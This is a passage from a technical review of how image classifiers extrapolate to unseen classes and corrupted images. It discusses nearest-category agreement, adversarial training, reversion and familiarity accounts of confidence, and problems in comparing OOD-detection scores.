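The same could happen with photographs. Suppose trucks are the missing class, a network labels 60% of them "automobile", and 40% of the trucks' nearest training images are automobiles. If the other eight labels are used equally often, random matching gives an agreement of 0.27, which is higher than the average of 0.24 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. Agreement above $1/C$ is therefore not enough to show that a network responds to which training image is nearest. The real agreement may still not be due to chance, since the real label shares may be much more even than in this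 example.

Skewed labels could also contribute to the difference between robust and ordinary networks, if robust training makes a network more often predict a few labels that are common among the neighbours. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions far from the training data often move towards a constant, which gives some reason to expect skewed labels there. One can check this by shuffling the neighbours' labels among the test images of one class and recomputing the agreement many times. The real NCG accuracy minus the shuffled average is the part that depends on the individual image.

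Robust training also made the networks less accurate on the classes they had trained on, so their higher agreement does not mean they were better classifiers overall. With airplanes withheld from CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 0.900 on the other nine classes. TRADES reduced this to 0.716 with a radius of 2 and 0.660 with a radius of 4.

### Beyond the training radius

The obvious explanation for the higher agreement is that robust training makes a network's label constant around each training image, and some unseen images fall inside these regions. Yang and colleagues tested this by estimating the size of the regions. The empirical robust radius of a training image is the distance to the closest image an attack could find that the network labels differently. If a test image is closer to its nearest training image than this radius, the network's robustness can directly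 explain the agreement.

For 186 of the 190 models checked, fewer than 2% of the OOD images were that close. The true share is probably smaller, because an attack may miss the closest adversarial example, which tends to make the estimated radius too large. Constant regions containing fewer than 2% of the images can't account for a 10-point rise on CIFAR-10, so training on small changes must have affected the labels of images much further away.

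Even ordinary CIFAR-10 test images are an average distance of 9.21 from their nearest training image, more than four times the radius of 2.

The long reach may arise because robust training changes which image properties the network can use. Pixel-level texture may separate two classes well, but an attacker can erase it with a small change, so a robust network has to rely on larger differences, such as broad areas of light and dark. Those differences also dominate pixel distance. The network and the nearest neighbour could then agree because both depend on the same coarse properties, even when the test image is far from both classes. This would fit the loss of clean accuracy, since texture often helps to classify ordinary images. Removing fine detail from the training and test images would test this directly, by showing whether an ordinary network then agrees with the nearest neighbour as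 often as a robust one does.

A more deliberate way to raise agreement is to fit the constant regions to the training data. The Voronoi cell of a training image is the set of all points closer to it than to any other training image. A network that gave each cell the label of its training image would be a nearest-neighbour classifier. If the regions around all training images have the same fixed radius, one region can extend into the cell of an image with a different label, while others remain much smaller than they could be.

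Yang and colleagues therefore also tried training variants based on sub-Voronoi regions, which stay within the limits set by the cells. Suppose the closest training image with a different label is 7 units away. Every point within 3.5 units of the original image is then closer to it than to any image with another label, so a network can be constant throughout a ball of that radius without contradicting the nearest-neighbour rule. A ball with a fixed radius of 4 would include some points closer to the image with the different label, where a constant network could contradict the rule.

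These variants use information about neighbouring training images during training, so a high NCG accuracy would partly reflect their design. The effect of TRADES on agreement is more interesting because TRADES uses no such information.

### Agreement on corrupted images

Yang and colleagues also computed NCG accuracy on 255 sets of corrupted images, each with one type of corruption at one severity. Agreement in pixel space was above $1/C$ on all 255, but many sets contain the same photographs, so the results are not independent. Networks trained with TRADES again agreed with the nearest neighbour more often than ordinarily trained networks did. The table gives the NCG accuracy of TRADES at radius 2 divided by that of ordinary training. The ratios for unseen classes are approximate because they come from rounded averages.

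| Dataset | Unseen classes | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 | 1.35 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.6 | 1.36 |
| ImgNet100 | 1.0 | 1.66 |

On CIFAR-10 the two ratios are nearly the same. On ImgNet100 robust training made no visible difference for unseen classes, but its effect on corrupted images was largest there. A radius too small for large photographs therefore can't fully explain the unseen-class result. The effect on corrupted images was also weaker in feature space, so the claim that robust networks behave more like nearest-neighbour classifiers depends partly on how one measures distance.

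The similar ratios on CIFAR-10 may also have different causes. The nearest training image to a corrupted image of a cat can be another cat, and a network that classifies the corrupted image correctly will then agree with that neighbour's label. This can't happen for an image from an unseen class, because no training image has its true label.

Suppose a network labels 80% of some lightly corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 35% of their nearest training images have the right label. Even if the network's predictions are unrelated to the neighbours' labels, both will be right for 28% of the images. They will also make the same mistake on just over 1%, if wrong answers are spread evenly. The NCG accuracy is then about 0.29, nearly three times the chance level of 0.1, although the network's predictions don't depend on which training image is nearest.

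Something close to this seems to have happened with the mildest Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network agreed with the nearest neighbour on 34% of the images and was correct on 88% of those. Both were therefore right on about 30% of all images and shared a wrong label on only about 4%. If 35% of the neighbours had the right label, as in the example, the network gave the same label as a wrong neighbour about 6% of the time (4% out of 65%). Random labels would match a wrong neighbour 10% of the time.

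Yang and colleagues found that networks were more often right on corrupted images when they agreed with the nearest neighbour than when they didn't. The same is true in the made-up example, where the network is right on 95% of the images where the two agree and 74% of the rest. Two imperfect classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree, as long as both do better than guessing. The finding could help someone who wants a confidence score for corrupted images, but it isn't evidence that nearness to a training image causes the network's answer.

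Comparing TRADES with ordinary training removes part of the problem, since both networks are given the same images with the same neighbours, but the networks' accuracy still affects agreement. Adversarially robust training can improve accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, as Mu and Gilmer noted, and a network that recognises more corrupted cats will agree with more neighbours that are cats. Lower accuracy on clean images should reduce agreement when the corruption is mild. To compare the two tests more fairly, an experimenter could count only corrupted images whose nearest neighbour has a label different from the image's true class, so that agreement would mean the network had misclassified the image as the neighbour's class.

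Severe corruption can move images closer to the training data. Reducing contrast to the most severe level cut the average pixel-space distance from a CIFAR-10 test image to its nearest training image from 9.21 to 3.44. A faded image is close to uniform grey, and the training set contains some fairly smooth, low-contrast pictures. Severity and distance from the training data are therefore not interchangeable, even within a single type of corruption. A few smooth training images may also be the nearest neighbours of a large share of the faded images, which would skew the neighbours' labels and raise chance agreement above $1/C$.

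### How many examples the nearest category requires

Yang and colleagues also give a theoretical example in which a small training set is enough for NCG but almost certainly misses part of the training distribution. Some regions are rare, and each training example comes from one of them with probability only $\varepsilon$. In the one-dimensional case, 32 examples are enough for NCG, while $t = 1/(100\varepsilon)$ examples will probably all miss the rare regions. With $\varepsilon = 0.00001$, $t$ is 1,000.

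The probability that one example misses the rare regions is $1 - \varepsilon$, so the probability that all $t$ independent examples miss them is $(1 - \varepsilon)^t$. Bernoulli's inequality gives a lower bound:

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^t \ge 1 - t\varepsilon = 1 - 1000 \times 0.00001 = 0.99$$

The exact value is about 0.99005. One inequality in the published proof points the wrong way, but this argument gives the same conclusion.

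A simpler case shows why so few examples can be enough for the nearest category. Half the data lie in a small cluster around −1 with the label "A", and half lie in a small cluster around 1 with the label "B". The rare regions lie further out on either side, and each has the same label as the cluster on its side. The chance that 32 examples all come from the same cluster is about one in two billion. Once the learner has an example from each cluster, it can put a boundary near 0 and label the rare regions correctly without any examples from them.

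A detector has a harder problem because it must accept points from the rare regions and reject points from the empty space around them. A sample of 1,000 examples will probably contain no evidence that the rare regions exist. A classifier can therefore follow the nearest category closely and still provide very little information about where its training distribution ends. The theorem shows only that such distributions exist, with rare regions chosen to make the difference large. How closely photographs resemble these distributions is an empirical question.

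### How robust networks differ from nearest-neighbour classifiers

A later study, *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024), compared the two kinds of classifier directly, close to the training images. It starts from a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule. If the closest training image with the right label is 6 units from a test image and the closest with a wrong label is 8 units away, then no change to the test image smaller than 1 unit can alter the answer. Such a change adds less than 1 to the first distance and takes less than 1 from the second, so the right label stays closer. In general, the answer stays the same for any change smaller than half the difference between the two distances.

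For a training image, the first distance is zero, so if images of different classes are always at least $d_0$ apart, the nearest-neighbour classifier is perfectly robust on its training images up to $d_0/2$. The same holds for test images as the number of training examples goes to infinity. Hagai and Weiss acknowledge earlier work showing that the classifier's accuracy under attack approaches zero when classes overlap. They argue that separation is a fair assumption here, because researchers choose attack sizes small enough to leave the true label unchanged.

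Hagai and Weiss then made 135 two-class problems from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), such as "dog" against "frog". The table shows average accuracy in per cent for the 45 CIFAR-10 problems. In the "per-value" attack, each colour value can change by up to 8 levels out of 255. In the "total" attack, the whole change can be up to 1.74 in pixel distance. For the tuned version of TRADES, they chose the best settings for each problem.

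| | Clean test images | Per-value attack, test | Total attack, test | Total attack, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 75.1 | 58.8 | 53.0 | 100.0 |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2 | 58.5 | 14.1 | 14.4 |
| TRADES, tuned | 92.7 | 73.4 | 27.9 | 29.3 |

TRADES trained against the per-value attack and, with tuning, resisted it clearly better than the nearest-neighbour classifier did. It did much worse against the total attack, even on its own training images. Hagai and Weiss found a similar pattern when they tested 69 published robust networks for the full ten-class task. The nearest-neighbour classifier resisted the total attack better than almost all of them.

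Hagai and Weiss describe the total attack as only slightly different from the one used in training. This description slightly favors their argument. A length of 1.74 is exactly enough to include every change that the per-value attack allows, but it also allows changes concentrated in a few places, such as turning a single pixel from black to white, which has a length of $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.73. The total attack is therefore strictly stronger, and some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

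Their clean accuracy for ordinary training, 86.0%, also looks odd. It is below that of both versions of TRADES, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that more weight on robustness lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. The ordinary networks may have been poorly trained, so they are not a reliable baseline, but the comparison between TRADES and the nearest-neighbour classifier doesn't depend on them.

The last column is the most relevant to NCG. The nearest-neighbour classifier kept the right label everywhere within 1.74 of every training image. Even the tuned TRADES networks failed on about 70% of training images, so each of those images had a point very close to it where the network didn't give the nearest category's label. A robust network can therefore disagree with the nearest-neighbour rule even close to the training images, where its training should have made the two agree.

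This is compatible with the higher agreement that Yang and colleagues found further away. An attack searches for a nearby image that causes a mistake, while NCG accuracy averages over images not chosen to fool the network. A network can agree with the nearest neighbour at almost every point in a region and still fail at a few points that an attacker can find. The networks were also trained differently. Hagai and Weiss trained theirs on two classes and mostly against the per-value attack, while Yang and colleagues used pixel distance for the training radius.

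Neither study supports replacing a network with a nearest-neighbour classifier in pixel space. The nearest-neighbour classifier labelled only 75% of clean images correctly in Hagai and Weiss's two-class CIFAR-10 problems, where guessing gives 50%, and they advise against using it for image classification. They consider nearest neighbours in other feature spaces more promising. The guarantee would then apply to distances between features, so a developer would also need to show that a small change to the pixels can't cause a large change in the features.

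## Competing accounts of how classifiers extrapolate

NCG accuracy measures which label a network gives to an unfamiliar image, but it doesn't show why the network gave that label or how confident it was. Researchers have offered three main accounts. In the first, the output moves towards a fixed guess. In the second, confidence drops because the image lacks features the network has learned. In the third, confidence grows towards certainty far from the training data, which seems to contradict the other two.

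### Reversion to a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues, in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that outputs on unfamiliar inputs move towards the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. They call this guess the optimal constant solution:

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f, y_i)$$

where the $y_i$ are the training labels and $L$ is the training loss. For a classifier trained in the usual way, with cross-entropy loss, the best constant guess is the share of each label in the training set. A training set of 60 cats and 40 dogs gives 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and CIFAR-10 gives 0.1 for every class.

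The argument starts from the observation that a trained network's layers respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space. The features of training images lie mostly along those directions, but the features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside them, so each layer passes on less of the signal and the features shrink. Each layer also adds the same numbers, called biases, for every image. If the signal becomes weak enough, the biases determine the output, and in trained networks the biases alone produce an output close to the optimal constant solution. The output should therefore approach that constant as images become less familiar.

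Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. The test sets included CIFAR-10-C, sketches of ImageNet classes, blurred faces and skin photographs from other countries. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its images from the training images. The OOD score is the average probability this classifier gave that a test-set image came from the test set. It is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when they are perfectly separable. They measured the gap between the network's output and the constant with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are equal. In general, the higher the OOD score, the closer the outputs were to the constant.

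When classes are equally common, near-uniform predictions may just mean that the logits were close to zero. Kang and colleagues argue against this explanation using networks that they trained to output a mean and a variance instead of class probabilities. The predicted variance grew as images became less familiar, whereas it would have fallen if the outputs had just shrunk toward zero.

Another set of networks, trained to study cautious decision-making, gives similar evidence. These networks predicted a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the right label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for any label is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$. As CIFAR-10 images became noisier, the predicted rewards moved towards −3.5 for every label, and the networks abstained more often. If the outputs had only shrunk, the predictions would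 have moved towards zero.

They also checked the proposed mechanism. In the later layers, features shrank as digits were rotated further or photographs became noisier. When they removed the image's contribution at a late layer, leaving only the biases, the output was close to the constant. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed similar trends, as did smaller networks with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither. Their theorem adds less support because it shows that the output of certain deep networks collapses if the features miss one narrow direction in some layer, but doesn't prove that unfamiliar images miss it.

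The pattern failed in two cases. Adversarially altered digits produced larger features than ordinary digits did, and their outputs were further from the constant. In a network that estimated people's ages from photographs, blur moved the output towards the constant but impulse noise moved it away. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network treated the uneven texture of the noise as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for noisier faces.

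The account predicts that as corruption becomes more severe, average confidence will fall and the output will approach the label proportions in the training data. It should predict the same as unseen classes differ more from the known ones, but the main experiments don't test this. All eight datasets involve covariate shift. Two of them withhold subclasses, but the broader class label remains correct, as it did for the withheld apes.

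### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) try to explain in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* why the maximum logit detects unseen classes. Most features in a trained network respond to patterns that help to recognise the known classes, such as ears or wheels. The logit for a class is a weighted sum of these features. An object from an unseen class has fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features with positive weights, and the largest logit is lower. On this account, the detector responds to the absence of familiar features, not to anything new in the image.

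In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of known classes activated about ten features above a level of 1, while images of unseen classes activated about six. To find out which features mattered, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight classes of object from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which each object's outline is marked. They blurred only the object in each photograph and recorded how every feature changed. They counted a feature as a familiar part of a class if it had a positive weight for that class and blurring weakened it.

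They then examined 857 photographs of seven withheld kinds of object. In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, the loss of familiar features lowered the logit by 6.2 points relative to an average image of the predicted class. The other features that blurring affected lowered it by only 1.3 points in total. Across all the photographs, the familiar features explained most of the differences in maximum logit.

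This is good evidence that missing features matter, but the breakdown leaves out features that blurring barely changes. One such feature could be inactive in ordinary pictures of dogs and have a negative weight for "dog". If a fox activated it, the "dog" logit would fall because of something present in the picture.

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that hiding a known object will make it look like an unseen one to the detector. With intact photographs, the AUROC between known and unseen objects was 0.671. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, it fell to 0.540, so the detector could barely tell a blurred known object from an intact unseen one. The maximum logit should therefore fall as a corruption gets more severe if the corruption hides familiar features, but it could rise if the corruption creates something resembling them. Noise that looks like wrinkles is an example,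 so the hypothesis easily explains one of Kang and colleagues' exceptions. For unseen classes, the score should depend on how many features they share with a known class, and close lookalikes should be hard to detect.

Two other predictions held but are weaker evidence. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from each class's average features. The maximum logit scored 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10, and 0.732 against 0.515 on the Hard ImageNet split. They attribute this to the maximum logit using only the features relevant to each class. However, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that the Mahalanobis score also depends heavily on the size of the features. In one test, halving the size of the OOD features made every OOD image pass as known. Scaling all features to the same size greatly improved detection,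 so a poor Mahalanobis result may come from how the score treats size.

They also predicted that training on extra classes would help. On CIFAR-100, adding 80 classes to the ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score used only the ten known logits. But extra classes can help in a way the hypothesis doesn't describe. If "lion" is a known class and "tiger" an extra one, the network can learn that stripes count against "lion". A striped animal from an unseen class would then get a lower "lion" logit because of a feature that is present.

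More recent work supports the premise about weak features but questions how much detectors must rely on it. *DAVIS* (2026) reports that OOD images tend to produce weaker, more uniform activations than images of known classes do. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue that small weights in the last layer suppress information that could separate known from unknown classes. Their detector uses the features both before and after the weights are applied, and removing either set made it worse. The familiarity hypothesis may therefore describe the usual scores well without setting a limit on what a detector can do. The success of Long and colleagues' linear probe is consistent with this interpretation.

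### Growing confidence far from the data

The account of growing confidence starts from the structure of networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function, plus a constant, in each. Now multiply an image $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves in a straight line away from the all-black image. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. It therefore crosses finitely many regions and eventually stays in one for good. In that last region, the confidence in class $k$ is

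$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{\alpha (v_l - v_k) \cdot x + a_l - a_k}}$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are the slope and constant for class $k$. If $k$ has the steepest slope in the direction of $x$, every exponent falls without limit and $p_k$ approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens for almost every starting image, as long as no two classes have identical slopes in a region.

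The theorem doesn't determine how far the image has to move. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that the outputs of ReLU networks become almost linear just outside the range of the training data. A straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the outputs along each direction from the origin. They also proved that the slope settles at a rate proportional to $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance from the origin. The proof covers two-layer, infinitely wide networks trained with squared loss to predict a number, so it has little direct bearing on image classifiers. A linear output could also have a slope of zero.

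Many newer networks replace ReLU with GELU, a smoother function. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted small GELU networks to a parabola and found that the outputs of 14 of the 15 grew without limit on both sides of the data. The output of a network with sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off instead.

This account makes no firm prediction about unseen classes or corruption severity for images within the normal pixel range. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem needs an unbounded space, whereas pixel values run from 0 to 1. To test images within that range, they started from random noise and raised $\alpha$ until a network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then reduced every value above 1 to 1. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images.

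However, if the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying them by 8.1 pushes about 88% of them to the maximum. The resulting images are mostly white with scattered darker or coloured dots. They show that high confidence is possible within the pixel range, but not that ordinary corruptions cause it.

### Whether reversion and growing confidence conflict

Rocha and colleagues conclude that both accounts are correct in their own settings. They say that unbounded growth occurs only in networks that predict numbers and have no normalisation, and point out that softmax outputs can't grow without limit. This distinction is useful, but the accounts still conflict because softmax confidence can approach 1, as Hein and colleagues proved. Reversion also doesn't require normalisation, since Kang and colleagues also observed it in networks without any.

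These accounts can both be right, because the same network can become more confident when an image changes in one direction and revert toward equal class probabilities when it changes in another. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying every pixel by a positive number multiplies every logit by the same number. If the logits for an image are 4, 1 and 0, doubling its pixel values raises the top confidence from 0.94 to 0.997, and dimming the image lowers it. Pixel limits restrict how far an image can be scaled up, while fog, blur and low contrast often weaken the patterns that the network uses.

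The accounts still disagree somewhat about images whose pixel values stay within the valid range. Hein and colleagues measured the average softmax confidence of CIFAR-10 networks on several kinds of image. In the table, ACET is a method that trains networks to assign equal probabilities to all classes on noise images and on the worst nearby alterations of them.

| Test images | Ordinary training | ACET |
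|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

With ordinary training, confidence was lower on every unfamiliar set than on the known classes, as reversion predicts, but no average was close to the 0.1 that full reversion would give. Confidence was also higher on noise than on CIFAR-100, although the noise contains no objects. Reversion is therefore better understood as a common tendency than as a rule that more unfamiliar images always get lower confidence. In the ACET column, training lowered confidence on noise without changing it on CIFAR-100, so low confidence on meaningless images is poor evidence of low confidence on unseen classes.

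### The label and the confidence can behave differently

A classifier's label for an image may stay the same even if its confidence reverts completely to that of a constant guess. For example, a classifier might have three equally common classes, no biases in its last layer, and logits of 4, 1 and 0 for an ordinary image. If an image's features shrink by some factor, all its logits shrink by the same factor. The distance in the table is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the constant guess of one third for each class.

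| Feature scale | Logits | Top confidence | Distance from constant | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.82 | first class |
| 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0 | 0.74 | 0.35 | first class |
| 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 0 | 0.41 | 0.02 | first class |

At a scale of 0.1, the output is almost the constant guess, but the predicted label is unchanged. If the nearest training image belongs to the first class, the network's label matches that image's label in every row. NCG accuracy depends only on labels, while Kang and colleagues' measure depends on all the probabilities, so a network can have high NCG accuracy and still revert to a constant.

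Biases can break this pattern. If the last layer adds 0.5 to the second logit, the label changes to the second class once the features shrink below one sixth of their original size. Under strong reversion, many different images should then get the same label, which would skew NCG accuracy.

Accuracy on corrupted images gives a rough check on whether a classifier has reverted to giving every image the same label. If it had, its accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes would be 0.1%. AlexNet still gets 8% right under impulse noise, averaged over the five severities, so its labels must still depend on the image, however low its confidence.

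### Observations that would separate the accounts

Reversion and familiarity are hard to separate with ordinary tests, because both start from weaker features and usually predict lower confidence. To tell them apart, an experimenter could train a classifier on nine cats for every dog and then increasingly blur pictures of dogs. Reversion predicts that confidence in "dog" will fall, but that the top confidence will later rise towards 0.9 as the answer changes to "cat". The familiarity hypothesis predicts a lower maximum logit but doesn't specify where the output will settle. If confidence instead settled near 0.5, the network would be losing its signal without reverting to the best constant guess.

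Another test would use unfamiliar images full of familiar features, such as dogs cut into pieces and rearranged. Under the familiarity account, logits should remain high if the pieces still activate the right features. If unfamiliarity itself drives reversion, the output should move towards the constant. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024), which comes fairly close to this test, reports that cropped OOD images were easier to detect than resized ones and attributes this to cropping destroying familiar structure. But cropping also makes the images differ more from the training data in other ways, so both accounts can explain the result.

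To connect either account with growing confidence, an experimenter could take the change a corruption makes to an image, extend it in a straight line beyond the pixel limits, and record the logits and feature sizes along the way. A fall in confidence followed by a rise would show reversion and growth in the same network. Running the experiment with and without clipping values to the pixel range would show how much the limits matter.

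The recent work described here tests parts of these accounts but doesn't compare them directly. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves a form of reversion for models that make predictions about tables of data. It shows that such a model gives all sufficiently distant inputs the same prediction if its attention weights become nearly equal across the training examples. Image classifiers don't normally attend to their training examples when making predictions, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

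## Why scores on the two tests are hard to compare

Suppose a classifier has an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting unseen classes and an accuracy of 60% on blurred images. We can't tell from these numbers which change it handles better, because they measure different behaviour. The AUROC also depends on which classes the experimenter withheld, and the accuracy on how much blur they added.

### What counts as a good result

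A classifier for cats and dogs should reject a fox, because no label fits, but it should normally label a noisy image of a cat. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that a system should flag a change in what the object is and be robust to changes caused by the camera or by image compression. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, argue that the second kind of change, called covariate shift, can be worth detecting too. Detecting it may reveal AI-generated pictures, for example, or show that a sensor has drifted and predictions are becoming unreliable.

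A detector can therefore have at least three goals, and they disagree about which images it should reject.

| Image and label given | Detect new classes | Detect wrong answers | Detect any shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, "cat" | accept | accept | accept |
| Clean cat, "dog" | accept | reject | accept |
| Noisy cat, "cat" | accept | accept | reject |
| Noisy cat, "dog" | accept | reject | reject |
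| Clean fox, "dog" | reject | reject | reject |

Which detector scores better on the same images can depend on whether the goal is to detect new classes or wrong answers. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that the maximum logit had an AUROC 0.007 higher than softmax confidence at detecting new classes, but 0.028 lower at detecting wrong answers.

A system that rejects most images of unseen classes may also reject many corrupted images that it has labelled correctly. When the cut-off is set to reject 75% of the unseen-class images in *ImageNet-OOD*, softmax confidence also rejects 18% of the correctly labelled images in ordinary ImageNet and 54% of those in ImageNet-C. ViM, a newer score, rejects 22% and 85%. An AUROC computed from clean images of known classes and images of unseen classes does not measure how many correctly labelled corrupted images are rejected.

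For someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers, the best remedy is probably to test how well the classifier's wrong answers can be detected, both on images from unseen classes and on corrupted images. Unreadable images then need no special rule, because the classifier will get most of them wrong and should reject those. But classifiers make different mistakes, so two classifiers tested on the same photographs should reject different images. A weak classifier with many obvious mistakes could get a high AUROC, so the experimenter should also report accuracy.

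### Scores with different chance levels

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an accuracy of 0.1 on ten equally common classes. The chance score for NCG accuracy depends on how skewed the labels are. For average precision, an estimate of the AUPR, the chance score is the share of test images that come from unseen classes.

Ahmed and Courville trained networks on kinds of hound and on kinds of spider, withholding each kind in turn. Softmax confidence detected the withheld kind with an average precision of 23.9% for hounds and 21.2% for spiders. These scores look similar, but chance was 8.3% for the 12 kinds of hound and 16.7% for the six kinds of spider. One can correct for this by rescaling a score $s$ with chance level $c$:

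$$s' = \frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

This gives 0.17 for hounds and 0.05 for spiders, so the spider result is barely better than guessing.

Rescaling scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect does not make the values in between comparable. An accuracy of 55% on ten classes and an AUROC of 0.75 both become 0.5, although accuracy is the share of images labelled correctly and AUROC is the share of image pairs ordered correctly. It is better to use one measure for both tests, such as the AUROC of softmax confidence for separating clean images of known classes from each shifted set.

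A score of 0.5 may be the wrong baseline for corrupted images. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a check using five untrained ResNet-50 networks with random weights. Such a network has no training distribution, so no image should count as more out of distribution than any other. Detectors applied to these networks scored about 0.5 on unseen classes, as expected, but above 0.5 on severely blurred images and below 0.5 on noisy ones. Blur probably weakens the response of almost any filter, trained or not, while noise strengthens it.

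An AUROC of 0.65 is weaker evidence that the network has learned to recognise its training distribution when the test uses blurred images than when it uses unseen classes. Running the test on an untrained copy of the network gives a better baseline and takes little compute.

### No common scale of difficulty

Corruption severity 3 has no equivalent among unseen classes. Designers choose the strength of each corruption separately, and the same corruption can have different effects at different image sizes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an early paper on ImageNet-C, reports that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels do not predict robustness on larger ones. Researchers often call both kinds of shift "near" or "far", but Gabetni and colleagues point out that for covariate shift these words mainly describe difficulty rather than a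 strict measurement.

In *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) give unseen classes their own severity levels. They average a network's confidence on some images of each unseen class and keep others for the test. Higher confidence means higher severity, because the class is harder to reject. The levels run from 0 to 10, and level 5 contains classes of median difficulty.

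An experimenter could rank corruptions in the same way and compare the median corruption with the median unseen class, but both medians depend on which corruptions and classes the designers chose. Using this comparison to decide which shift lowers confidence more would also be circular, because confidence defines the levels. Each network also has its own levels, so level 5 may contain different classes for different networks.

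In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoid this circularity by measuring shift with a separate model, CLIP. They doubt that anyone can draw a sharp line between in and out of distribution, and compare the problem to asking how many grains of sand make a heap. Their benchmark, IS-OOD, therefore grades images by how far they have shifted, with eight levels of semantic shift and eight of covariate shift, for a total of 64 groups.

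CLIP represents images and text as comparable lists of features, so Long and colleagues could learn to separate content from style using text alone. They wrote descriptions that differed only in the object or only in the style, such as a photograph or a sketch. They trained a rotation of the feature space so that the first half of the features responded mainly to the object and the second half mainly to the style. Applying this rotation to an image's features splits them into a semantic half (object) and a covariate half (style). They measured the image's shift in each half as its distance from the tenth-closest ImageNet image, which is less sensitive to unusual ImageNet images than the distance from the closest one.

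They applied this to 11.6 million images from the full ImageNet database and tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. The table gives the average change in AUROC for each additional level of shift.

| Detector | Per semantic level | Per covariate level |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | +0.056 | −0.020 |
| KNN (distance to training features) | +0.066 | −0.022 |
| ODIN (adjusted softmax) | +0.053 | −0.005 |
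| GradNorm (size of gradients) | +0.013 | −0.006 |

The AUROC of softmax confidence rises by about 0.39 from the lowest level of semantic shift to the highest, and falls by about 0.14 from the lowest level of covariate shift to the highest. Long and colleagues conclude that semantic shift is the main influence on most detectors. That is true for the range of images they tested, but the two kinds of level differ in the amount of change they represent, because each is a step in a different set of features and the researchers chose how wide to make the steps. If they had made the covariate steps three times as wide, covariate shift would have had about as large an effect per level as semantic shift.

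Long and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's text and image features do not match perfectly. The separation is also incomplete, because CLIP still classifies 7.3% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly using only the covariate half. This accuracy is 73 times the chance level of 0.1%, though they consider it extremely low.

### A different network for each test

Testing on an unseen class requires training a new network on fewer classes and fewer images, while a corruption test can use the original network. In *Probing Predictions on OOD Images via Nearest Categories*, Yang and colleagues trained networks without one class for the unseen-class test and with all classes for the corruption test. Any difference between their two sets of results could therefore come partly from differences between the networks.

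Withholding a class can change how accurately the network classifies the others. When Ahmed and Courville withheld each CIFAR-10 class in turn, accuracy on the remaining nine ranged from 95.6% without horses to 97.1% without cats. Removing cats probably makes the task easier because cats are easily confused with dogs.

Long and colleagues, who ran the tests on dog breeds, also offer a theory of which OOD images a classifier can detect. They consider a linear classifier whose classes form round clouds of points. After training, its output depends only on the directions in which the centres of the known classes differ, and $k$ classes have at most $k-1$ such directions.

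Suppose the centre for cats is at (0, 0), for automobiles at (1, 0) and for trucks at (1, 1). A classifier trained on cats and automobiles uses only the first coordinate, so it can't tell the average truck from the average automobile. With trucks in the training set, it uses both coordinates. A corruption that reduces the second coordinate then makes trucks look like automobiles to the three-class classifier but doesn't affect the two-class one. Withholding a class can therefore change a classifier's robustness to corruption as well as its response to that class. Real networks are not linear and don't discard unused directions so completely, but they could plausibly show the same tendency.

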